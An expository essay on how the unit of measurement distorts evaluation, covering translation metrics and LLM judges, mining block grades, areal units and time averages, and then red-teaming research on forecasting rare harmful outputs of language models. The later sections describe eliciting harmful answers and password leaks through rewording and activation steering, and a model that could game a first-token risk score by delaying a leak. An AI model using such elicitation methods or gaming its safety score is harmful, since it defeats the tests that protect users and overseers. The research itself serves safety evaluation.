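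Using metrics to choose outputs caused more trouble. Pombal and colleagues had a translation model generate 20 candidates for each sentence, then used a metric to pick one through minimum Bayes risk decoding. This method treats the other candidates as stand-in references and picks the candidate that scores best against them. The baseline was greedy decoding, in which the model always adds the most likely next token. COMET and BLEURT are neural networks that score translations, and chrF counts matching character sequences.

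| English–Chinese output | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| Chosen with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| Chosen with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

If COMET had not been used to choose the translations, a COMET gain of this size would mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. Here, though, the other three metrics fell. People do tend to like translations chosen with COMET, so the method may bring some real improvement, but the COMET score exaggerates it. At WMT 2024, a system that chose its outputs with COMET came first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs, but not in the human evaluation.

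This happens because selection stops the errors from cancelling. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good and the metric's errors are normally distributed. The highest-scoring candidate then has an expected error of about 1.9 standard deviations in its favour. The same bias occurs on every sentence, so averaging over 2,000 sentences does not reduce it. Real candidates differ in quality and the method is less direct, but the scores are inflated for the same reason.

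System averages also hide which sentences are damaged. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs sentence by sentence, COMET and chrF still agreed on the direction of change for about 63% of sentences, and the disagreement came from roughly a third. Human scores showed a similar distortion. Evaluating with another metric helps less than one might hope, because neural metrics are trained on similar data and share some errors.

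Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which needs no new human ratings. They take translations from a system that did not use COMET and train a random forest model to predict each COMET score from the scores of several other metrics. They then use the model's predictions to replace the inflated COMET scores of the system that did use COMET.

The improvement is small. On WMT 2024 data, agreement with human rankings was 0.8278 with MintAdjust and 0.8277 with plain COMET. Among the strongest systems, it rose from 0.678 to 0.685. Restricting the inputs to metrics that compare translations with a reference raised the overall figure to 0.851, but Pombal and colleagues found that combination by trying several on the same test data.

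Another experiment changed only the order of aggregation. An existing method averages each metric over the test set and then combines the averages. Combining the metrics for each sentence first, then averaging, raised agreement among the strongest systems from 0.648 to 0.676. That is no better than plain COMET, and the change made no real difference over all systems.

### Language models as judges

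Many researchers now prompt a general-purpose language model to grade translations. Lavie and colleagues tested 12 such models at WMT 2025, along with older metrics and new submissions. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The two columns of scores use different measures, so only the ranks are comparable between levels.

| Metric or judge | Across systems | Rank | Across segments | Rank |
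|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 1 | 0.489 | 18 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 2 | 0.352 | 31 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 4 | 0.558 | 1 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 4 | 0.554 | 2 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 6 | 0.543 | 6 |

The split between system and segment performance has therefore persisted even though BLEU no longer dominates. Language models now top the list for ranking systems but place far down it for scoring single segments. Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the older metrics did on segments. They note that the 2025 texts were longer and deliberately difficult, so results from other years may differ.

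Interference also affected the system rankings. When Lavie and colleagues left out translation systems that might have been tuned on metrics, the score of one version of COMET rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, had already warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among outputs, and they left the official ranking to human raters.

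*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of the two levels outside translation. It had 48 judges score the answers of 63 AI systems to 500 instructions, and compared the resulting rankings with one based on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. The best judge's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the human one, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Judges that did better on single answers did not always rank systems better.

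Gera and colleagues explain that a ranking depends on both the number of a judge's errors and how they are spread across the systems. Suppose system X's answer is better than system Y's in 52% of comparisons. A judge that gets 30% of verdicts wrong at random will pick X in 50.8%, and will rank the two correctly given enough comparisons (about 15,000 for reasonable confidence). A judge that gets only 5% wrong, always in favour of Y, will pick X in 47% and rank them incorrectly however many comparisons it makes.

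*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found this sort of bias in a study of search engines. Human assessors placed a selected group of reference rankers above every ranker built on a language model, but language-model judges completely reversed that order.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems. The models agreed little with the human voter on single comparisons, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the disagreement is noise, since each comparison had only one voter. For the system rankings, the median tau was 0.67, and the five judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8.

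Averaging worked well for the two best judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had kappas of only 0.27 and 0.30, but either could match the human result on 22 of 23 pairs of systems with 25 verdicts. GPT-6 Luna, the judge with a tau of 0.17, failed to match it on 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 verdicts. It favoured Anthropic's systems much more than human voters did, which fits Gera and colleagues' account, although nine systems are too few to rule out chance from the rankings alone. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues also found that automatic rankings get much worse when the systems are close in quality, as Mathur and colleagues had found for translation.

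Using an LLM judge to pick single answers brings back the sentence-level problem. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within prompts. Most of the variance was between prompts, so by the decomposition used on Robinson's census data, the within-prompt part contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. Picking the top-scoring answer gained 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one.

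When Landesberg asked the same model to compare two answers directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and the share of the possible gain achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were very easy, and the benefit was less reliable with four candidates, but the judge could evidently provide much of the missing information.

### When ranking systems is enough

Wei defends system-level validation on the grounds that it matches how researchers use metrics, since they report average scores to show that a new system beats an old one and compare them to choose model designs. For these purposes, it doesn't matter if BLEU misjudges a sentence about Lanzmann. Landesberg likewise accepts that overall correlations can be suitable for comparing models across many prompts.

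The defence works if people use the metric only to rank systems, the systems differ by about as much as those in the validation study, and the metric's errors don't favour any of them. Developers who tune a system on the metric break the last condition, even if the metric's errors favoured no system before.

The granularity test separates these problems. Recomputing the correlation from the same scores over single sentences, or without the outliers, shows that a metric with a correlation of 0.97 across systems can't be trusted everywhere, but it doesn't make the metric better at judging sentences. Interference mostly fails the test because the inflated errors are already in each sentence's score, and neither a finer unit nor a different average removes them.

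A metric that ranks translation systems well can still be poor at identifying disastrous translations. Lavie and colleagues tested how well metrics could flag translations that human raters had scored below 10 out of 100. Their measure, the F1 score, combines the share of bad translations caught with the share of flags that were correct. For English–Bhojpuri, where some systems produced a mixture of languages, a second human rater scored 78%, while GPT-4.1, the best of the 12 language models at ranking systems, scored 39%.

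## Ore samples and mining blocks

Mines apply a threshold to blocks of rock, much as people flag bad translations by applying a threshold to single sentences. Trucks take a block to the mill if its grade, the amount of metal in each tonne, is above a cut-off, and to the waste heap otherwise. However, geologists measure grades on drill cores, which are cylinders of rock a few centimetres across, while a block may be ten metres along each side. The diggers can't separate a rich streak in a block from the poor rock around it. Change-of-support theory grew out of attempts to predict block grades from core grades.

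### Why blocks vary less than cores

Suppose a block contains n core-sized volumes. Each has a grade with variance σ², and two volumes from the same block have an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the block's mean grade is then

var(block mean) = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the n grades, which has n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average. If the grades were uncorrelated, the variance would fall to σ²/n, which is how averaging over 2,000 sentences removes most of a translation metric's random error. If the grades were identical, the variance wouldn't fall. Rock is usually in between because neighbouring pieces tend to be alike.

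Suppose a gold deposit has a mean grade of 2 grams per tonne (g/t) and a standard deviation of 1 g/t between cores. Each block contains 16 core-sized volumes, and the correlation between the grades of any two volumes in a block is 0.2. The block variance is then (1/16)(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 0.25, so the standard deviation between blocks is 0.5 g/t. A real block holds far more than 16 such volumes, but as the number of volumes grows, the variance approaches ρσ² = 0.2, so the standard deviation only falls to 0.45 g/t.

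The correlation depends on the size and shape of the block as well as on the rock. In general, the variance of a block's mean is the covariance between two points, averaged over all pairs of points in the block (Craigmile, 2014, *Spatial change-of-support and misalignment problems*). Larger blocks contain more pairs of points that are far apart, and distant points are usually less alike, so the means of larger blocks vary less.

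Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer, found a related rule in data from the Witwatersrand gold mines:

variance of cores in the deposit = variance of cores within blocks + variance of blocks in the deposit.

In the example, the total variation of 1 splits into 0.75 within blocks and 0.25 between blocks. A mine that can only accept or reject a whole block cannot make use of the variation within it. The rule has the same form as the split of Robinson's covariances into a part within states and a part between states.

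### The wrong amount of ore

Suppose a planner treats the distribution of core grades as the distribution of block grades. Suppose also that both distributions are normal and that the cut-off is the grade at which the gold just pays for the milling. The gain from a tonne of ore is then its grade minus the cut-off. The last two columns of the table give the total gain divided by the number of tonnes in the whole deposit, assuming the mine can sort the rock perfectly.

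| Cut-off (g/t) | Cores above | Blocks above | Gain if cores could be sorted (g/t) | Gain from sorting blocks (g/t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 1.083 | 1.004 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.399 | 0.199 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.083 | 0.004 |

At a cut-off of 3, the planner expects about seven times as much ore as the mine will yield. At a cut-off of 1, the planner expects too little. Because the error changes sign at the mean, no single correction factor for tonnage works at every cut-off. The error also grows quickly in the tails. At a cut-off of 4, 2.3% of cores qualify but only about 3 blocks in 100,000 do. The choice of unit therefore matters most for rare events, such as very rich blocks or rare failures of a widely used AI system.

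A plan that uses core grades overstates the gain at every cut-off, even where it understates the tonnage. The mine can discard anything below the cut-off, so the gain from a piece of rock with grade z is max(0, z − cut-off). This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, sorting small pieces individually is worth at least as much as sorting them together by their average grade.

Real gold grades are usually skewed, with many poor samples and a few very rich ones. This skew would change the percentages, and the tonnage error might change sign at a cut-off other than the mean.

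Paige distinguishes two calculations that are easy to confuse. One finds the share of points in a block that fall below a threshold, and the other finds whether the block's mean does. The right order of steps depends on the unit in which the consequence occurs. The mill receives the whole block, so the planner should average first and then apply the cut-off, and the finer calculation gives the wrong answer. For Denny's animal at changing temperatures, the calculation runs in the opposite order, because the animal's metabolism responds to each temperature as it occurs.

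### Why rich-looking blocks disappoint

A mine that knows the correct distribution of block grades still has to decide which blocks to mill. Suppose it drills one core in each block and mills the blocks whose cores contain more than 3 g/t. Those cores average 3.53 g/t, but their blocks average only 2.38 g/t, so the mine loses money on a typical tonne.

This happens because a high reading comes partly from a rich block and partly from a rich spot within it. The covariance between a core and its block's mean equals the block variance, 0.25, and the core variance is 1. If the grades are jointly normal, the expected block grade is

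2 + 0.25 × (core grade − 2).

A block whose core reads 4 g/t therefore has an expected grade of 2.5 g/t, and the core would have to read 6 g/t for the expected grade to reach 3. Low readings underestimate the block's grade on average. If the mine discards every block whose core reads below a cut-off of 1 g/t, the discarded blocks average 1.62 g/t.

According to *Regression revisited (again)* (2015), Krige introduced this kind of regression for mine grades in 1951. It later became the basis of simple kriging, a method for predicting grades from nearby samples. South African engineers called the problem the "regression effect", and its more general name is conditional bias. *Conditional bias in resource estimation* (Rossi and Badenhorst, 2021) defines conditional bias as a difference between an estimated grade and the average true grade of the places given that estimate.

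Block kriging extends the regression to any number of cores. Let **z** be the list of core grades, **Σ** the table of covariances between the cores, and **c** the list of covariances between each core and the block's mean. If the mean grade μ is the same everywhere, Craigmile's formula for the predicted block grade becomes

μ + **c**ᵀ**Σ**⁻¹(**z** − μ).

The term **c** gives more weight to cores that have more in common with the block, and the inverse of **Σ** reduces the weight of cores that largely repeat one another. With one core, the formula reduces to the regression above. With two cores from the same block, each gets a weight of 0.25/1.2, or about 0.21. If both read 4, the predicted grade is 2.83, compared with 2.5 for one core. If the mine measured all 16 volumes, each would get a weight of 1/16 and the prediction would equal the block's true mean.

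The example has no remaining conditional bias because it uses the true mean and correlations, which have to be estimated at a real mine. Rossi and Badenhorst say that all resource estimates have some conditional bias, and that the amount depends on sample spacing.

Correcting the bias also makes the predictions vary too little. The one-core predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.25, half that of the true block grades. About 3 in 100,000 of the predictions exceed 3 g/t, although 2.3% of the blocks do. Kriged grades are therefore bad for forecasting how many blocks are rich, though they are good for choosing which blocks to mill. For the forecast, Paige describes simulating many sets of grades inside a block, each consistent with the samples, then averaging each set and counting how often the average falls below the threshold.

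The tonnage error and the disappointing blocks both pass the granularity test, because the quantity is still grade and the correction comes from working out how cores relate to blocks. But the engineer needs an estimate of the correlation as well as the core grades, and estimating it requires a record of where each core came from.

### Points, areas and surfaces

Predicting a block from cores is one of several changes of support. The page of Gotway and Young's 2002 review that Paige reproduces has a table of them, adapted from earlier work by Giuseppe Arbia:

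| Data describe | The process occurs at | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Points | Kriging at unsampled places |
| Areas | Points | Ecological inference |
| Points | Lines | Drawing contours |
| Points | Areas | Block kriging, spatial smoothing |
| Areas | Areas | Areal interpolation, misaligned zones |
| Points | A surface | Environmental monitoring, exposure assessment |
| Areas | A surface | Remote sensing |

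One study can involve several of these changes. Gotway and Young give the example of research on air quality and illness. Illness occurs in individuals, but health records may be available only as area totals, and air quality varies continuously across space. The researcher therefore has to relate area totals to individuals, and individuals to a continuous surface. Better instruments would not remove the second difficulty.

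### Redrawing the boundaries

When the data describe areas, the results can depend on the choice of boundaries. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, and it has two parts. The scale effect is a change in results when the areas get larger. For example, Robinson's correlation between race and illiteracy was stronger across census divisions than across states. The zoning effect is a change in results when the areas stay the same size but the boundaries move.

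Suppose a city has four neighbourhoods with equal populations:

| Neighbourhood | Unemployment | Burglaries per 1,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| North-west | 10% | 12 |
| North-east | 12% | 10 |
| South-west | 12% | 14 |
| South-east | 14% | 12 |

Across the four neighbourhoods, unemployment and burglary have a correlation of zero. If the city groups them into a northern and a southern district, unemployment is 11% and 13%, and burglary is 11 and 13, so the two rise together. With a western and an eastern district, unemployment is still 11% and 13%, but burglary is 13 and 11, so one rises as the other falls. Two districts are too few to measure a correlation, but the direction of the relationship depends on how the city draws the boundary.

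In 1979, Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor combined the same small areas in different ways and obtained what they called "a million or so correlation coefficients". Gotway and Young explain that the problem is much weaker, or disappears, when researchers combine areas at random. It is strongest when they combine neighbours, because some neighbours are much more alike than others and merging them smooths the map unevenly.

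Craigmile recommends building a statistical model at the finest scale possible and then aggregating its results. That isn't always an option, since the data may exist only for large areas, or different variables may be recorded on different maps. Zhukov and colleagues reviewed political science articles that study variation within countries and found that 20% changed the geographic support of a key variable.

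They propose two measures of how risky such a change is. Relative nesting measures whether the original areas, called source units, fit inside the new ones, called destination units. For each source unit, one squares the share of its area that falls in each destination unit and adds up the squares. A source unit that lies wholly inside one destination unit scores 1, one that a boundary cuts in half scores 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and one that falls equally into ten destination units scores 0.1. Relative nesting is the average of these scores:

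RN = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ/aᵢ)²,

where N is the number of source units, aᵢ is the area of source unit i, and aᵢⱼ is the part of it that lies in destination unit j. Relative scale (RS) is the share of overlaps in which the source unit is smaller than the destination unit. An RS of 1 means pure aggregation, and 0 means there is none.

Zhukov and colleagues tested the measures on 2014 election results from the US state of Georgia, using voting precincts, congressional districts and a grid of hexagons.

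| Change of support | Nesting | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Precincts to districts | 0.98 | 1 |
| Precincts to hexagons | 0.92 | 1 |
| Districts to hexagons | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Districts or hexagons to precincts | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0 |

They estimated the competitiveness of the election in each destination unit (1 minus the winner's margin) and compared the estimates with the official results. Errors were smallest when adding up small units that nest inside larger ones, and largest when splitting large units into smaller ones that don't nest. Simulations with random maps showed the same pattern. For variables like temperature, which don't depend on the size of the area, the median error was 1.02 in the tenth of cases with the worst nesting, 0.63 in the middle tenth and 0.35 in the tenth with the best.

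Kriging did surprisingly badly in Georgia. Zhukov and colleagues created an artificial outcome that rose by 2.5 for each unit of competitiveness, then tried to recover this slope from the converted data. With universal kriging, a version that also uses other variables such as population, the median estimate was 2.4 too low, which erased almost the whole relation. With simple overlays, which assign each source unit to the destination unit it overlaps most, the median estimate was only 0.15 too low. They note that kriging can produce estimates that are too smooth and that its results are sensitive to the model of how similar nearby places are. A model that works for ore may therefore work poorly for election data.

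The choice between a ratio of sums and an average of ratios, which affects BLEU, also arises when converting vote margins to new areas. One can convert the vote counts and then calculate the margin, or convert the margin directly. Converting the counts works better when the units nest well and the task is mostly aggregation, while converting the margin works better when they nest badly.

The mining problem remains even though every drill core lies inside one block and is smaller than it, which by these measures makes the change as easy as it can be. Precinct votes add up to a congressional district's total because the precincts cover the whole district, but drill cores leave nearly all of a block unmeasured.

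### Averages over time

An averaging window, such as a month, is a one-dimensional support. In a random walk, daily changes are independent of one another. *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (Working, 1960) shows that the changes between successive averages of such a series are correlated.

Windows of two days are enough to see why. Let p be the price on day 1, and let e₂, e₃ and so on be the changes on the following days. The average over days 1 and 2 is p + e₂/2, and the average over days 3 and 4 is p + e₂ + e₃ + e₄/2. The change between the two averages is

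e₂/2 + e₃ + e₄/2,

and the next change is

e₄/2 + e₅ + e₆/2.

Both changes between averages contain half of e₄, the price change on day 4. A rise on day 4 affects only half of its own window, so part of its effect on the averages appears in the next window. If each daily change has a variance of 1, each change between averages has a variance of 1.5, and successive changes have a covariance of 0.25. Their correlation is therefore 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17.

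For windows of d days, Hallerbach (2000), in *Cross- and Auto-Correlation Effects Arising From Averaging*, gives Working's result as

correlation = (d² − 1) / (2(2d² + 1)).

The correlation between successive changes is 0.235 for a five-day trading week and 0.249 for a month of 21 trading days, and it approaches 0.25 as the window grows. Changes two or more windows apart are uncorrelated. Monthly changes in the average also have a standard deviation nearly 20% lower than changes between month-end values.

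Early stock market research ran into this problem. Alfred Cowles and Herbert Jones reported in 1937 that stock price changes had a predictable structure. According to Dimand and Veloce's *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices* (2010), Cowles and Working both showed in 1960 that averaging had produced part of this result.

Oil price forecasters often work with monthly averages and test their models against a "no-change" forecast, which assumes that next month's average will equal this month's. If prices follow a random walk and a month has 21 trading days, forecasting next month's average from the last day's price instead of this month's average cuts the mean squared error by 46%. A model could therefore beat the usual benchmark and seem skilful just because it uses recent prices. Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden, in *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real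 Price of Crude Oil*, found that even improved models could not beat a no-change forecast from end-of-period prices, and concluded that oil prices are harder to predict than people had thought.

Mixing data with different supports can also bias estimates. The US Federal Reserve publishes monthly interest rates as averages of daily ones, while share prices are easy to get for the last day of each month. Hallerbach calculated the effect of using both to estimate how shares respond to interest rates. With 21 trading days in a month, the estimated response is more than 20% too small, and the proportion of variance explained (R²) falls by almost 60%. Data on US interest rates and the S&P 500 share index from 1990 to 2000 roughly matched these calculations.

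A statistical filter that removes the false correlation between successive changes barely helps. The estimated response is still about 16% too small, because the filter doesn't recover what happened within each month. The bias comes from the mismatch between the two supports, so the analyst can remove it by using month-end values for both series or by averaging both over the same days. Averaging works if the daily changes are independent over time, because the two averaged series then have the same correlation with each other as the month-end series.

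### When measurement changes the sample

Change-of-support theory assumes that measuring the units doesn't change them. The gold in a block stays where it is, whatever unit the geologist chooses and however much money depends on the reading, so a core's covariance with its block stays the same when the mine starts using cores to make decisions.

The formulas can fail if someone with a stake in the result chooses the sample. Suppose a contractor wants each block to look rich, and can secretly test all 16 core-sized volumes and submit only the best. In the gold example, the submitted cores average about 3.6 g/t. The kriging formula reduces this to an estimate of 2.4 g/t, but the blocks average 2 g/t. The formula corrects for luck in a core drilled without knowledge of the grades, but the contractor picked each core because its grade was high.

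People can also change the units themselves. Zhukov and colleagues point out that electoral districts can change shape in response to the politics under study. In the city with four neighbourhoods, a mayor who wanted to show that burglary falls as unemployment rises could divide the city into a western and an eastern district. A measure of nesting would not expose this choice, because each neighbourhood fits entirely inside one of the new districts.

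## Safety tests on thousands of queries and deployment on billions

A mine can tolerate a few misjudged blocks because its losses add up block by block. But some AI failures do most of their harm the first time, as when a model reveals a secret that nobody can take back. Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and report the failure rate per query. The harm from such failures depends instead on whether any query fails during deployment, when a popular model may receive billions.

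Avoiding every failure requires all n queries to succeed. If each fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table shows this for a model that fails on one query in a million.

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing wrong with this model. Passing the test is also weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails on one query in a thousand has a 37% chance of passing and would fail about a million times in a billion queries.

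### Measuring how close a query comes to failing

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic-led attempt to forecast deployment failures from tests in which none occur. A language model samples its answers at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred, but the probability can show that one query is a thousand times more likely to produce it than another, even if neither has done so yet.

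Jones and colleagues derive three measures of deployment risk from these probabilities. Here pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Highest elicitation probability among n queries | max pᵢ |
| Behaviour frequency | Share of queries above a threshold τ | P(p > τ) |
| Aggregate risk | Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per query | 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) |

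These measures can give different results. Suppose every query to one model has an elicitation probability of one in a million, while another model always fails on one query in a million and never on the rest. Both have the same average failure rate, and over a million random queries both have an aggregate risk of 63%. But the second model has a query that always makes it fail, and anyone who finds that query can reuse it or share it. A limit on the average failure rate wouldn't distinguish the two models.

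### Extending a line from the highest scores

The worst query in a deployment of a million is usually far worse than anything in a test set of a thousand, so Jones and colleagues have to extrapolate. They first convert each elicitation probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value from minus infinity to infinity, so every point on an extrapolated line corresponds to a valid probability.

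Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line with a negative slope:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds, which is their forecast of the worst score among n queries:

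ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose that, according to the fitted line, one query in 100 scores above −2.6 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.2. Each tenfold increase in n then adds 0.4 to the forecast.

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.6 | 0.0000014 |
| 1,000 | −2.2 | 0.00012 |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 0.0024 |
| 100,000 | −1.4 | 0.017 |
| 1 million | −1.0 | 0.066 |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but the line predicts that a million queries would include one that produces a failure about 7% of the time.

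The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and other rare values. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three standard forms. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is nearly straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues argue by analogy with the scaling laws of model training that elicitation scores should follow the Gumbel form, but this is an empirical question.

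### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their baseline assumed that all the test queries' scores followed a normal distribution, which means that −log p followed a log-normal distribution.

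| Worst-query forecasts | Line through top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is, and the baseline produced about twice as many of these as the line did.

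Jones and colleagues also report that 86% of misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude when they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. That result is for one combination of test and deployment sizes, with a fairly large test set, whereas the 72% covers many combinations, including forecasts from only 100 queries. Accuracy improved considerably with larger test sets.

For behaviour frequency, the line's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with between 3.3 and 4.0 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller for aggregate risk, where the errors were 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to fail, so a developer who searches only for a reliably harmful query can miss it.

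Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated without sampling answers. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and searching them for a keyword. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were larger, which leaves less room for large errors.

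### When the test set lacks the worst kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. That assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. They also warn that a line through ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test set, and that the set may be too small to show what the extreme tail looks like. Their largest extrapolation was just under a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold.

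*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces the forecast's error to three causes. Noise in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. A tail that curves instead of following a straight line can make the forecast too high or too low. A rare kind of query that is missing from the test set makes it too low.

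In a constructed example of the third cause, prompts try to make a model reveal a password, and 0.32% of them are especially effective attacks. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case a line fitted to it describes only ordinary prompts. A deployment set of 891 prompts has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

The problem also appears outside constructed examples. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

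For the granularity test, replacing the average with a maximum or an "at least one" rule helps only if the sample contains the relevant kinds of query. If common queries carry no information about rare ones, no method can forecast the rare ones from common queries alone.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its behavior on a small test set predicts its behavior on a large deployment set. They create these sets by repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2.

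Training on a risk score creates a new granularity problem. The score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could improve its score by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them, and in 170 of those the leak came only after the first token. The trained model never leaked it, so it hadn't learned to delay the leak. But the score would have missed 44% of the original model's leaks.

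### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A test that samples one answer per query can also miss failures on the queries it contains. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. They compared each model's most likely answer with 10,000 random samples, and used another model to judge whether each answer was harmful.

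| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | With at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the single-answer test, but repeated sampling separates them by ten percentage points.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate over 10,000 samples. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms are rarer than this, at least on that model's answers, but the accuracy of the right-hand column still depends on how often the judge errs on rare cases.

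Sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it relative to the altered one. An answer that is a thousand times more likely under the altered model counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With it, Jones and colleagues could base their forecasts on the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of one fixed sentence.

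These probabilities depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the worst rewrite raised the probability from 0.0002 to 0.45. Testing one wording therefore gives little information about a request that users will phrase in thousands of ways.

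Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the rewrites to forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the random split would have put versions of almost every request in both groups, so this didn't test the missing-query problem.

### Many steps in one task

The same arithmetic applies within a task if a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all t steps right with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

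Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task a model can complete with probability s. The answer is

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes the tasks it can complete ten times as long, but the gain looks small on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make AI progress seem to slow down even while the tasks that models can complete are quickly getting longer.

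The formula assumes that accuracy is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns.

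Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. With histories of the same length, models made more mistakes on turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no better at handling histories that contained errors. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were unaffected by earlier errors.

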